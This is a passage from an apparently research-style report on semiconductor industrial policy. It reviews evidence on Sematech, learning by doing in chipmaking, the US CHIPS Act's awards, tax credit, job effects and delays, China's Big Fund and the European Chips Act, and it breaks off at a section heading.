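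Irwin and Klenow compared Sematech members with non-members among 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, allowing for each company's age, past research and usual level of spending. Members' research spending fell by 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales relative to non-members. This reduction came to about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending. Even counting the government's $100 million a year, total research spending was about $200 million a year lower than it otherwise would have been.

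The members could have spent less on their own research without learning less. With 14 members and a matching subsidy, each dollar from one member came with $27 from the others and the government. If the members had been identical, each dollar of joint research would have had to replace about 9 cents of each member's own spending to explain the cut.

The study has weaknesses. Its sample included only 6 of the 14 members, and SEMATECH may have changed what non-members spent. A later review, *SEMATECH Revisited*, calls the effect small and only marginally significant. "Marginally significant" seems too harsh, since seven of the eight main estimates are more than 2.5 times their standard errors.

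Irwin and Klenow found that SEMATECH membership had no reliable effect on investment in plant and equipment, the outcome closest to capacity. Their productivity figures were too volatile to support a conclusion. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales relative to non-members, and Intel believed it was saving $200 million to $300 million through better production in return for about $17 million a year. The Bush Center points out that some of the equipment makers SEMATECH supported still went out of business within a few years.

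The American industry recovered after 1987, but SEMATECH was only one possible reason. The dollar also fell, demand shifted from memory toward microprocessors, and a 1986 trade agreement pushed Japanese companies to cut output. In their earlier study, Irwin and Klenow estimated that this agreement had about the same effect on two generations of memory chips as a 25 percent rise in Japanese producers' costs.

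### Learning in memory chips

Learning by doing is the fall in unit cost as a producer's total past output grows. In chip-making, much of it comes from rising yield, the share of chips that work. A company may discard as much as 90 percent of its early output and less than 10 percent later. A subsidy that gets a company started early can give it a lasting lead if it keeps what it learns to itself, but if the knowledge spreads, its rivals gain too.

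Irwin and Klenow measured both effects in dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the main working memory of computers. They had quarterly sales for 32 companies from 1974 to 1992 but no cost data, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. Under their assumptions about competition, a company with 18 percent of the market has a cost, net of the future savings that extra output brings, equal to 90 percent of the price. They estimated how fast costs fell with experience, which they defined as a company's own past output plus some fraction of other companies' past output.

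Chipmakers' costs fell by an average of 20 percent with each doubling of their experience. A company gained about a third as much experience from a chip made by another company, whether in the same country or abroad, as from a chip it made itself. But the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as any one company, so most companies gained more experience from other companies' production than from their own. A government that subsidizes its own chipmakers therefore also helps foreign ones lower their costs.

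These results give little support to the idea that Japanese companies had a special advantage. They learned no faster than others in seven of the eight product lines tested, and they did not start with lower costs. Japan's joint research should have helped its companies learn more from each other than foreign companies did, but the data were too imprecise to tell.

Experience with one generation of chip lowered the cost of the next in only two of seven cases. When 64K chips arrived, seven companies with no DRAM experience entered the market and five companies left. This helps explain how a latecomer such as Samsung could enter the market. It also means a lead won with subsidies may not last, because each generation sold for only three to five years.

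The main difficulty is telling learning apart from progress that would have happened anyway. When Irwin and Klenow let costs fall with time as well as with experience, the average learning rate was still 18 percent, but the estimate for one generation dropped to 1 percent and the estimate for the next rose to 32 percent. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, another study of DRAM, reports less learning once it accounts for companies selling several products, and more learning early in a product's life than later.

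### Three ways to measure chip subsidies

Goldberg and colleagues wanted to measure subsidies in the modern chip industry, where governments disclose much less than economists need. They combined historical evidence with text classification of policy records and a cost model.

For the text method, they started from an existing dataset of industrial policies that software had identified in Global Trade Alert, a database of trade measures. They searched it for chip policies announced from 2010 to 2022, checked each one by hand and looked up its cost. This gave them 58 policies, most of them subsidies. The method captures what governments announced, which can differ from what they spent. It also misses support announced before 2010. According to *Industrial Policy in the Global Economy*, Balsinde's summary of a talk by Goldberg, Taiwan subsidized the industry heavily in the 1990s.

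China's support was the hardest to estimate because its provinces do much of the spending. Goldberg and colleagues added provincial figures that a Chinese market research firm had given to the Financial Times, but they didn't know how the firm had calculated them. With these figures included, China committed $42 for every $1,000 of its average annual economic output, compared with $51 for South Korea. They conclude that China's support is large but not exceptional for the size of its market.

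That conclusion depends heavily on South Korea. One South Korean plan from 2021, which the researchers value at $72 billion, accounts for more than 90 percent of the country's total. Without it, the South Korean figure would be about $4 per $1,000. The $39 billion for manufacturers in the US CHIPS Act is roughly $2 per $1,000. By this measure, China and South Korea both look exceptional.

The cost model gives the conclusion more support. It uses a survey by the Global Semiconductor Alliance, an industry group, of companies that design chips and pay foundries to make them. The data run from 2004 to 2019, exclude memory chips and cover about a fifth of the wafers that such companies bought worldwide. Each response gives an order's price, quantity and features, and the foundry's country.

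The researchers first estimated how strongly buyers react to prices, which indicates how large a markup foundries can charge. They subtracted this markup from the price to get the cost, then removed cost differences explained by wafer features, local wages, technology type, date and production experience. If a country's foundries still had lower costs than Taiwan's, the researchers counted the difference as a subsidy. The gap was 6.8 percent for Japan, 6.6 for South Korea, 6.3 for China, 6.2 for Singapore, 4.9 for Europe and 4.3 for the United States.

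Any advantage that the researchers did not measure, such as cheap electricity or better management, also counts as a subsidy in this method. A grant toward building a fab may not show up, because the model uses the cost of making one more wafer. Small changes in method also affect the estimates. Europe had the second-largest gap, at 9.1 percent, in the slides from October 2025, but the second-smallest by February 2026. China was in the middle both times.

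### Learning across borders

The same model produced new estimates of learning. They depend on which sources of experience the model allows.

| Sources of experience | Fall in cost per doubling of experience | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| A foundry's own output of the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also its output of other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output of the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

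Goldberg and colleagues prefer the last estimate because of differences in price patterns across countries. Taiwan and Japan usually introduced a technology at a high price and then cut it quickly. China and other latecomers started at a lower price, which then fell slowly. If each country learned only from its own output, these slow price declines would suggest that the latecomers learned little, but learning from the leaders as well would explain their low starting prices. The researchers can't rule out that the low starting prices came from government subsidies in the first years of production, but they saw the same pattern in every latecomer country.

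At a learning rate of 22.3 percent, a wafer that costs $1,000 to make costs $777 after experience doubles and about $604 after it doubles again. A foundry's cost falls by less if only its own output doubles, because part of its experience comes from other foundries' wafers. The estimates imply that a foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer of its own as from another foundry's. In a simplified example, eight foundries have each made a million wafers of one technology and nothing else. If all eight make another million, every foundry's cost per wafer falls by 22 percent. If a subsidy leads just one of them to make another million, its cost falls by 14 percent and the others' costs each fall by about 2.4 percent. A newcomer would start with slightly more experience than if it had made a million wafers itself.

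The estimated learning rate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. It barely changed under other assumptions about competition, but it was 44 percent in the October 2025 slides, twice the later figure.

The model shows that knowledge crosses borders but not how. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that customers and equipment makers spread much of it. For example, TSMC works with ASML to improve a machine, and ASML then sells the improved machine to other foundries. Licensing, joint ventures, foreign investment and the hiring of experienced engineers could also spread knowledge. All of these depend on companies choosing to share, so the researchers call cross-border learning neither automatic nor inevitable. If companies cut a country off, its foundries lose most of the benefit of other countries' subsidies and still lose customers to the subsidized foundries.

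In the 2010s Intel, Samsung and TSMC together owned a quarter of ASML and helped pay for its research on extreme ultraviolet lithography. When Intel joined, ASML promised that the results would be available to every chipmaker. US export controls now limit which advanced chip-making equipment China can buy.

### AI chips under export controls

A subsidy race could benefit everyone if knowledge crosses borders, because each country's spending would lower the others' costs. Goldberg and colleagues have suggested this possibility but have not yet tested it. Their slides list the effects of a subsidy race under next steps, and their February 2026 paper says that they are still simulating a contest between two countries. *Industrial Subsidies When There Is Learning-by-Doing*, an abstract for a related talk by Thurk, Goldberg and colleagues, says that learning amplifies a subsidy's effect while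 international competition for buyers such as Nvidia weakens it.

The data in these studies also don't cover today's AI chips. The survey data end in 2019, a year before TSMC began volume production at 5 nanometers, and makers of AI accelerators now use nodes of 3 to 5 nanometers. The survey leaves out memory, including HBM, and Goldberg and colleagues did not study learning in advanced packaging. Irwin and Klenow studied memory, but their data end in 1992, long before HBM existed.

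Export controls are a bigger problem because they may have changed the learning process. The estimates describe a period when most foundries could buy similar machines and work with the same customers, before the United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment in 2022. Balsinde, summarizing Goldberg's talk, writes that export controls "appear effective" in slowing progress, and cites China's difficulty in catching up at the frontier. But China was already behind before 2022, so the gap alone can't show what the controls did.

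If the controls block learning, Chinese subsidies must pay for experience that foundries elsewhere get partly for free. In the example of eight foundries, one that had never learned from the other seven would have costs about 28 percent higher. That figure may understate the obstacle at the leading edge, because a foundry without the right machines may be unable to make the chips in volume at any reasonable cost.

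## Evaluations of the US CHIPS Act

A subsidy helps a chipmaker learn only if it leads the company to make chips that it wouldn't otherwise have made. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 is a recent test of whether subsidies increase production in this way, which is the first step from subsidies to racing. Economists have measured the law's effect on jobs fairly carefully. Its effect on chip-making capacity is harder to judge because companies will not finish many of the plants for years.

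### Awards and preliminary deals

The US Commerce Department made nearly all its awards for chip plants between September 2024 and January 2025. By then it had promised up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans to two of those companies. The totals had barely changed when the Congressional Research Service reviewed the program in July 2026. The main addition was $275 million for the memory maker Micron.

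About 59 percent of the award money was for leading-edge logic, 20 percent for leading-edge memory, and 10 percent for current-generation and older chips. TSMC, Intel, Micron and Samsung together received 84 percent of the grants and loans. The award amounts are upper limits, since the Commerce Department pays as companies reach milestones, the last of which is due in October 2033.

Another 12 companies had signed preliminary agreements worth up to $1.6 billion in total, nearly half of it for Wolfspeed, but the Congressional Research Service could find no final awards for them. Every company with a final award had received it less than a year after its preliminary agreement, while all 12 of these companies had waited longer. At least two of them, Bosch and Powerex, have since received awards. Both appear in *CHIPS Program Office Awards* (2024), a list that NIST, the Commerce agency running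 the program, last updated in August 2026.

The Trump administration wanted better terms, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that federal funding of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. Only 2 of the 40 projects had grants of 5 percent or less. TSMC and Micron brought their grants below 4 percent by raising their planned investments to $165 billion and $200 billion, while Samsung's grant remained at 12.8 percent of a $37 billion project. The Congressional Research Service found no award that the government had publicly cut or cancelled, though Intel's became a purchase of shares.

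### The tax credit

The tax credit may be worth more to companies than the grants, and it has no fixed budget. It covers property essential to running a plant that makes chips or chip-making equipment. According to Leddy's *Bipartisan Push for Semiconductor Credit Extension, Expansion*, the original 25 percent rate applied to property that came into use after 2022. In 2025, Congress raised the rate to 35 percent for property that comes into use after that year.

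The date construction starts determines whether property qualifies for the tax credit, and the date it comes into use determines the rate. A fab begun in 2024 and opened in 2028 gets 35 percent, although the rate was 25 percent when construction started. The extra 10 percentage points came too late to affect the decision to start, so they are partly a windfall. They may still help a company finish a project it would otherwise have scaled back.

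*US Semiconductor Manufacturing Tax Credits Must Be Extended and Broadened* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, calls the CHIPS Act's manufacturing tax credit more important than the better-known $39 billion for grants and loans. If Samsung's whole $37 billion investment qualified at 35 percent, the credit would be worth about $13 billion, nearly three times the company's grant.

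Nobody knows how much the CHIPS Act's investment tax credit will ultimately cost taxpayers. The estimate when the law passed was $24 billion, but companies have since announced more than $825 billion of chip investments. If a quarter of that qualified for the credit at 35 percent, the credit would cost about $72 billion.

The credit does not apply to property whose construction begins after December 31, 2026. On November 19, 2026, Senators John Cornyn and Mark Kelly introduced a bill to extend it by five years. They represent Texas and Arizona, where Samsung and TSMC have their main American plants. The bill was still before the Senate Finance Committee on November 27, when the Korean outlet iNews24 reported on the campaign to extend the credit (Park 2026, *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*). Its leaders from both parties support an extension, according to the committee's *Crapo, Wyden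 Reaffirm Commitment to Extending Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit*.

In May 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association and 17 other business groups asked Congress to extend the tax credit and broaden it to cover chip design and other research (*Top Business Groups Urge Congress to Extend, Expand Successful Semiconductor Tax Credit*, 2026). Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel, wants the credit to last until 2032. He argues that tariffs give companies a reason to build in the United States, while the credit makes building affordable.

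Opponents of the tax credit object for different reasons. Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a data center subsidy and wants Congress to let it expire. York, an economist at the Tax Foundation, prefers to let companies in every industry deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, which would avoid favoring one industry.

Michel's description is only indirectly true, because the credit pays for chip plants, and data centers benefit if chipmakers pass on some of the savings. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended* (2025) reported that OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 to make the credit available to companies building AI data centers. That change would affect AI scaling much more directly, because it would lower the cost of building data centers as well as the cost of making chips.

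The deadline also makes the evidence harder to interpret. Companies have a reason to break ground before the end of 2026 even if they would otherwise have waited until 2028. A burst of construction just before the deadline would therefore partly reflect earlier starts rather than additional plants.

### Jobs in counties with chip plants

*Employment impacts of the CHIPS Act* (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025) uses quarterly job records for each county and industry through the end of 2024. Because other things were changing at the same time, including large federal spending on clean energy, the paper uses a method called difference-in-differences. This method compares the change in employment in places likely to benefit from the law with the change in similar places less likely to benefit. The difference between these two changes is a good estimate of the law's effect if both groups would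 otherwise have followed the same trend.

They made two such comparisons.

| Counties expected to benefit | Comparison counties | Extra chip jobs per county | Extra construction jobs per county |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 with a chip facility of any kind | 752 with high-tech employers but no chip production | 110 (12.7%) | 136 |
| 83 with a fab | 66 with chip facilities but no fab | 180 (11.8%) | 203 |

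Comparing chip counties with other high-tech counties gives a large sample, but a boom in the whole chip industry could look like an effect of the law. Comparing fab counties with other chip counties removes some of that problem, since a boom should reach both groups. But the law may also have helped chip counties without fabs, in which case this comparison would understate its effect. Both comparisons found positive results, which makes a mistake in either one less worrying.

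NBER's *Job Growth in Counties Targeted by the CHIPS and Science Act* (2026) finds that hiring rose before the act became law, starting in mid-2021, when the Senate took up and passed an earlier version of the bill with support from both parties. Most of the gains came over the next five quarters, and employment leveled off around the time President Biden signed the final law in August 2022. Chip company shares rose unusually fast on May 19, 2021, the day the earlier bill was introduced, and hardly reacted when the final law passed.

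The researchers conclude that companies hired because they expected the money. I find this plausible but not certain, because the worldwide chip shortage, which was also at its height in 2021, gave chip plants a reason to hire that other high-tech employers did not have. The shortage may also have affected fabs more than other chip facilities. The share prices show that investors expected the bill to help chip companies, but not how much of the hiring came from the bill.

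The national totals are rougher than the county estimates, and Erten and colleagues call them "back-of-the-envelope calculations". They estimate 15,000 to 16,000 direct jobs, which is close to the result of multiplying 110 jobs per county by 149 counties (about 16,400) or 180 by 83 (about 14,900). They add 15,000 to 30,000 indirect jobs in construction and supplier industries, though the evidence on supplier jobs is mixed. If some workers moved from comparison counties to chip counties, the method would also count their jobs as new, even though the country had gained none.

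The gains may not have lasted. Employment in the chip industry was between 180,000 and 188,000 from 2015 to 2020, peaked at over 205,000 in early 2023, and fell to about 190,000 by early 2025. The study's job records end just as that drop begins.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's estimate, cited by ITIF, is much larger, at 70,000 chip jobs since 2020 and more than 500,000 jobs in total. It includes research and design, as well as jobs attributed to other incentives, so it does not measure quite the same thing.

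For the AI race, the number of jobs matters less than the number of chips. A modern fab needs a great deal of equipment but few workers, so a small gain in employment could accompany a large gain in capacity. Erten and colleagues say that added investment and learning by doing may matter more in the long run than jobs. Data on changes in individual companies' investment and output won't be available for several years.

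### The cost per job in Arizona

Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, has about $300 billion of chip investment commitments that run through the 2030s. *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examines this one county. It uses a version of difference-in-differences that gives more weight to the places whose earlier job trends best matched Maricopa's, so it doesn't need to find a single county that resembles Maricopa.

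The affected industries averaged about 11,500 to 16,400 more jobs after construction began in the second quarter of 2021. Most of the gain was in construction, followed by suppliers, especially equipment wholesalers and engineering firms. Chip manufacturing employment showed no measurable net change because the new plants hired workers while existing ones cut jobs.

Federal grants cost about $136,000 to $190,000 for each job lasting one year, well above comparable estimates for other government spending. This figure excludes the tax credit, which would raise it. The figure should fall as more fabs open and suppliers move production to Arizona, but researchers expect it to remain high because fabs employ few people for their cost and Congress mainly wanted secure chip supplies.

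The Arizona result can be consistent with the gains that Erten and colleagues found in fab counties, because their estimate is an average across 83 counties and Maricopa could be an exception. The Arizona result also shows that jobs are a weak measure of capacity. One company can hire for a new fab while another lays people off, and the county's chip output may still rise a great deal.

### How much investment the law caused

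Additionality depends on what companies would have built without the law. In an interview with Ekelund (2026), *New SIPA Research Finds that the CHIPS Act Created Jobs*, Verhoogen argues that the job gains counter the criticism that the CHIPS Act is corporate welfare, because hiring in chip counties would not have pulled ahead if companies had taken the money and changed nothing. The gains are good evidence of some additionality, but they do not show how many of the 40 projects depended on the law, because companies can hire more people without building more fabs.

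Defenders of the law also point to construction. Scissors (2025) calls the law "unambiguously successful in boosting private investment" in *Does the CHIPS and Science Act Argue for Industrial Policy?*, a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favors free markets. Private spending on computer and electronics construction rose tenfold between 2021 and 2024, to $127 billion. Before the pandemic, it was just over $8 billion a year.

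Such a large jump is hard to explain without the law. But the construction figures include electronics plants other than fabs, and they would rise with building costs even if companies built no more floor space. Chip demand was also growing, and companies had other reasons to reduce their dependence on Taiwan. A before-and-after comparison attributes the effects of all these factors to the law. It can also miss part of the law's effect, because companies had already started to respond in 2021, when Scissors begins his comparison.

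Industry totals are even weaker evidence. In November 2024 NIST (2024) counted more than $450 billion in announced private investments and said that public money had caused them "in large part". The total has since passed $825 billion, for more than 160 projects in 30 states. These are plans, some extending well into the 2030s, and a company can postpone or cancel them at little cost. It also has good reason to announce a large number when officials are threatening tariffs or renegotiating its grant.

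When TSMC and Micron raised their planned investments, TSMC's grant stayed the same and Micron's rose by only $275 million, so each public dollar now appears to attract far more private money. The first grants may have helped the companies establish themselves and made later fabs more attractive. It is equally possible that both companies wanted to expand anyway because AI had raised demand, in which case the ratio of private to public money overstates the effect of the original grants.

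The companies' behavior suggests that the money did affect some decisions. GlobalFoundries committed to a second fab in Malta, New York, in July 2021, but local media reported in January 2022 that it was waiting for Congress to pass the CHIPS Act before submitting construction plans. TSMC cited uncertainty about its award when it delayed its second Arizona fab. Companies have an incentive to make such statements to get larger or faster grants, but GlobalFoundries also held back its plans.

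According to an industry article that the Congressional Research Service cites, fabs in the United States cost twice as much as fabs in Taiwan. If that is right, a grant at Samsung's rate and a 35 percent tax credit would together cover nearly half the cost of a US fab and close most of the gap. A company might then build in Arizona or Texas when it would otherwise have chosen Taiwan.

A subsidy that only moves a planned fab to the United States does not add to the world's capacity. If TSMC built a fab in Arizona that it would otherwise have built in Taiwan, the US government would gain a secure domestic supply, but AI developers would have no more chips, except in a crisis that cut off Taiwan. China would not face a larger rival supply either, because Taiwan and the United States are in the same bloc. The subsidies speed up AI only if they lead companies to build more capacity worldwide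 or build it sooner, which comparisons between American counties cannot measure.

In March 2025 President Trump said that companies did not spend the money on fabs, and argued that tariffs were a better incentive. The increase in construction is evidence against the first claim, though it does not show how companies spent particular payments. Pollard, in *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise*, worries that Intel depends on partnerships between government and private investors for much of its growth and relies on China for parts of its supply chain, but he thinks American chip-making has begun a slow recovery.

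Scissors also criticizes the law because the chips it targets will no longer be advanced in ten years, and he objects to the workforce diversity provisions that the Biden administration added to a national security program. He would expand the program but spend less than the original amount. He thinks similar policies can work in other industries only where there is strong long-term demand at home, experienced companies with money to invest, enough skilled workers, usable land and existing American technology.

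A subsidy is most likely to produce new plants in an industry with strong demand and experienced, well-funded companies, but those companies are also the most likely to build without one. This problem has grown since the AI boom began. Worldwide chip sales in March 2026 were 79 percent higher than a year earlier, so chipmakers have a much stronger commercial reason to expand than they had in 2022.

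The CHIPS Act very probably increased chip plant construction in the United States, but there appears to be no reliable estimate of how much. Its effect on the bloc's total capacity for advanced chips is likely smaller than its effect on American capacity. ITIF cites a forecast that the US share of advanced logic capacity will rise from almost nothing in 2022 to 28 percent by 2032, but this share shows where fabs will be, with little indication of how many more there will be.

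### Delays and their causes

A fab that exists only because of a subsidy still can't affect AI until it makes chips, and several of the largest projects fell behind schedule.

| Project | First planned opening | Later plan | Main reasons cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, first Arizona fab | 2024 | 2025 | Too few workers able to install the equipment |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | 2024 | 2025 | Slow federal funding, according to media reports |
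| TSMC, second Arizona fab | 2026 | 2028, then 2027 | Uncertain federal funding, then AI demand |
| Intel, New Albany, Ohio | 2026 | 2030 | Business needs and market demand |
| Amkor, Peoria, Arizona | 2027 | 2028 | Larger project and a change of site |
| Micron, Clay, New York | 2028 | 2030 | Shortages of labor and supplies |

Some of the delay came from the program itself. President Biden signed the law in August 2022, but the Commerce Department did not open applications until February 2023. It signed its first preliminary agreement in December 2023 and announced its first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the law. Officials had to check each company's finances and plans, and a presidential order had added aims such as attracting private investment and involving underserved regions. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could speed up reviews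 by reducing the number of criteria, though this would somewhat weaken accountability. Staffing may also slow the program, since the agency that runs it lost about 18 percent of its employees between 2024 and 2026.

Labor was a separate problem. TSMC could not find enough workers experienced in installing chip-making equipment, and it did not settle its dispute with unions over workers from Taiwan until December 2023. The Semiconductor Industry Association expects 58 percent of new jobs in chip-making and design, or 67,000 jobs, to be unfilled by 2030. The Commerce Department has given 13 of the 19 award recipients a total of $293 million for training.

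Environmental rules delayed some projects but not others. In 2024 Congress exempted certain subsidized plants from federal environmental review. Micron's project in New York still needed a review because the company planned to fill in more than 200 acres of wetlands, and the project faced a lawsuit when work began in January 2026. In Arizona, residents feared that chemicals from Amkor's packaging plant would get into their water. The company moved the plant to another site, but the city government attributed the move to market demand and a larger project.

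Customer demand made the biggest difference to how quickly subsidized fabs progressed. Intel and TSMC both won multibillion-dollar awards, but Intel delayed its Ohio fab by four years and warned in July 2025 that it might cancel the project if it could not find more customers. It was still building there in June 2026. TSMC moved up production at its second Arizona fab by a year, which an executive credited to demand from AI customers. In TSMC's case, AI sped up a subsidized fab, rather than subsidies speeding up AI. Subsidies can make a project affordable, but the Ohio case suggests they can't replace buyers.

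### The 2026 turn toward packaging, memory and optical links

On July 29, 2026, the Commerce Department signed letters of intent with seven companies for up to $874 million. The awards are not final, and officials still have to check the projects. According to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, the money would come from the program's research office, which is separate from the $39 billion for building plants. The government would also receive a minority stake in each company.

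The largest amount, up to $300 million, would go to GlobalFoundries for co-packaged optics, which put optical connections next to AI processors so data can travel as light. Commerce hopes the money will bring the technology forward by two to three years. Kepler would get up to $245 million for a new type of AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for ways to stack chips and connect them with thousands of wires. Extropic would get $75 million for processors that use natural heat fluctuations to solve problems with less energy. The other three companies would work on insulating materials, detection of counterfeit parts, and materials for lasers and light detectors.

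These projects address limits on AI computing, because faster connections and memory could make each accelerator more useful even if fabs did not produce more accelerators. The trade publication Electronics360 (2026) describes the letters as part of a fast-growing series of research awards aimed at AI bottlenecks. *U.S. Plans to Invest US$874 Million* (2026), from the market research firm TrendForce, also describes policy as moving beyond wafer fabs.

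The change is less complete than those descriptions suggest. Rallies' *GlobalFoundries Secures $375M Quantum Foundry Funding, Joins $125M AI Hub* reports that Commerce signed letters of intent in May 2026 for about $2 billion in quantum computing. The 2026 list of awards also includes $537 million in grants for rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals. In October the government announced up to $389 million for four companies' research on power semiconductors, which control electricity, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026). Few of these projects would do much for AI accelerators.

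The original program also funded packaging and memory. Its 2024 awards included up to $407 million for Amkor's packaging plant in Arizona and $958 million in grants and loans for SK Hynix, which has since broken ground on an AI memory plant in Indiana. Together, these awards are worth more than all seven letters of intent. Because they fund factories instead of research, they are likely to add to the supply of AI accelerators sooner, although Amkor does not expect to start production until 2028.

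## Program records from China, Europe, Japan and South Korea

China has financed chipmakers through a national fund since 2014, so it has a longer record than the US CHIPS Act. Europe, Japan and South Korea have combined money, technology and customers in different ways. Many of the new plants make chips that no AI accelerator uses, so these programs mainly test whether subsidies lead to chipmaking capacity, the first link in the chain.

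### China's national chip fund

The three phases of the Big Fund have registered capital of 139 billion, 204 billion and 344 billion yuan, a total of 687 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion at the exchange rates of the time. Registered capital is the amount shareholders have promised to pay in, which they can do over several years. The third phase dates only from 2024, so its figure is a poor measure of what chipmakers have received so far.

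Provinces and cities run their own chip funds, and state-owned insurers have begun to join them. China Life, the country's largest life insurer, announced a 5 billion yuan ($737 million) partnership in July 2026 (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*). The company called itself a provider of "patient capital", the Communist Party's term for money that tolerates risk and slow returns. A month earlier, a group of companies and state investors registered a 3.91 billion yuan fund (Cao, 2026, *China tech bets its chips on a US$577 million fund*). Both sums are commitments and are far smaller than the Big Fund.

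The second of these funds also shows why Chinese subsidies are hard to count. A fund backed by Shanghai's state capital holds 20 percent of it, and an affiliate of the private company Alibaba holds 10.2 percent. The largest investor, with 30 percent, is a subsidiary of the memory maker CXMT, which relied on state investment to grow. Counting the whole fund as public money would overstate the subsidy, but counting only Shanghai's share would leave out the public money in CXMT.

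China has missed its best-known target. In the Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, officials aimed for domestic suppliers to provide 40 percent of core components and materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Commentators usually apply these figures to chips. The market research firm IC Insights estimated that plants in China, including foreign-owned ones, made 16.7 percent of the chips sold there in 2021. In 2024 China imported about $386 billion of chips, more than twice what it exported.

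Some of China's subsidy money was wasted. Wuhan Hongxin, a foundry that planned to invest 128 billion yuan with local government support, closed in 2021 without reaching production. In 2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency investigated the head of the Big Fund and several managers of its investment company. In 2025 a court sentenced Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of the state-backed chip group Tsinghua Unigroup, to death with a two-year reprieve for corruption. These cases are evidence of weak oversight, but they aren't enough to determine what share of the fund's money was lost.

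Several companies that received money from China's Big Fund grew. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, made a 7-nanometer processor for a Huawei phone in 2023 without extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. YMTC became a significant producer of flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, and CXMT became one of DRAM. A program can build large companies and still miss a self-sufficiency target, especially when the home market is growing as fast as China's.

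### China's plans for 2030

Chinese officials released a new five-year plan for electronics manufacturing on September 15, 2026. The plan lists "full-chain breakthroughs in integrated circuits" first among its tasks for strengthening the industry's foundations, according to People's Daily Online's *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026). The chain runs from design software and materials to manufacturing equipment and packaging. Officials also promised support for AI clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips.

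The main numerical targets cover electronics as a whole. By 2030 the industry's larger companies should have revenue above 30 trillion yuan ($4.5 trillion) and spend 3.5 percent of it on research. The revenue target requires adding about 10 trillion yuan in five years, or growing roughly 8 percent a year. Revenue rose 18.5 percent in the first half of 2026, so the industry could reach that target by selling more phones and servers, even if it made no progress on advanced chips.

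A report from the Chinese state outlet Global Times, republished by the state-run People's Daily Online, cites chip sales of 1.73 trillion yuan in 2025, up 20.2 percent, and exports of $201.9 billion, up 26.8 percent, as signs of progress. Chinese export figures include the output of foreign-owned plants, such as Samsung's memory factory in Xi'an, so they overstate what Chinese companies achieved. But one analyst in the report, Zhang Xiaorong, named lithography machines, design software and high-end materials as weak points, and said the widest gaps were in advanced manufacturing.

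A separate plan would subsidize demand. Udinmwen (2026), in *China wants to spend nearly $300 billion on a national data center*, describes a national network of data centers that would run mostly on Chinese chips and cost $295 billion, about six times the capital of the third Big Fund. This is a reported plan, so the sum does not belong in totals of money already spent. If the plan goes ahead, Chinese chipmakers would have a large buyer even for accelerators worse than Nvidia's, provided they can make enough.

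### Europe's 20 percent target

EU leaders wanted Europe to make 20 percent of the world's chips, by value, by 2030. Its share was below 10 percent, and officials expected the market to double, so European output would have to roughly quadruple.

The EU's own budget supplies at most 3.3 billion of the European Chips Act's 43 billion euros, mostly for research. National governments pay the factory subsidies, and the European Commission decides whether each one is allowed under EU competition rules. The Commission can therefore block a project but has little power to choose where plants go or what they make.

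The law required the Commission to evaluate it by September 20, 2026, and the Commission published its evaluation on June 3 with a proposal for a replacement law. By the end of November 2025, the Commission had approved aid for 11 plants with more than 32 billion euros of combined public and private investment. By November 17, 2026, it had made more than 20 approvals, worth over 33 billion euros, according to its *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*. The later approvals seem to have added little money, though some companies have not disclosed their investments.

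The evaluation also credits the Act with more than 80 billion euros of "announced or planned" investment. About 25 billion of that is for projects that were announced, in preparation or awaiting a decision. Another 20 billion comes from a research and early-production program that the Commission approved in June 2023, three months before the Act took effect. Companies may have joined that program because they expected the Act, but it is hard to attribute all of its money to the Act.

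Plants take years to build, so most had produced nothing when the evaluators finished. They forecast that EU capacity will grow by 38 percent by 2030 while world capacity grows at about the same rate, leaving Europe's share near 8 percent. Its share of revenue could fall, because most of the new plants make older types of chip that sell for less. A study for the Commission estimated that without the Act the share would have dropped to 5.9 percent. If that is right, the Act has helped Europe keep its share but will not bring it near the target.

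The AI boom has made Europe's target of 20 percent of the market harder to reach. World chip sales were $796 billion in 2025, and forecasters expect $1.51 trillion in 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026). A 20 percent share would be worth about $300 billion in 2026, up from about $160 billion in 2025. Europe makes few of the AI processors and memory chips behind this growth.

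Outside judgments were harsher than the Commission's. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, found the strategy "very unlikely to be sufficient" to reach the 20 percent target. In September 2025 all 27 member states called the target "unrealistic and too broad". Lotito (2026), in *The European Chips Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, criticized the evaluation. The evaluators had only two years of evidence but called this limitation "rather marginal", and they mixed evidence about the first Act with expectations about its replacement. Only seven companies answered their survey of industrial chip users, although weak demand was one of their main findings.

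The public consultation has a similar weakness. In it, 62 percent of respondents thought the Act's measures for security of supply partly or fully met their objectives, but only 5 percent chose "fully".

The EU built useful research facilities. The EU and national governments put 3.7 billion euros into five pilot lines, small production lines where companies and institutes can test new processes. The evaluators expected all five to be fully working by the end of 2026. But industry groups told the European Commission that companies must still spend heavily to adapt the results to their own equipment.

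### Magdeburg and Dresden

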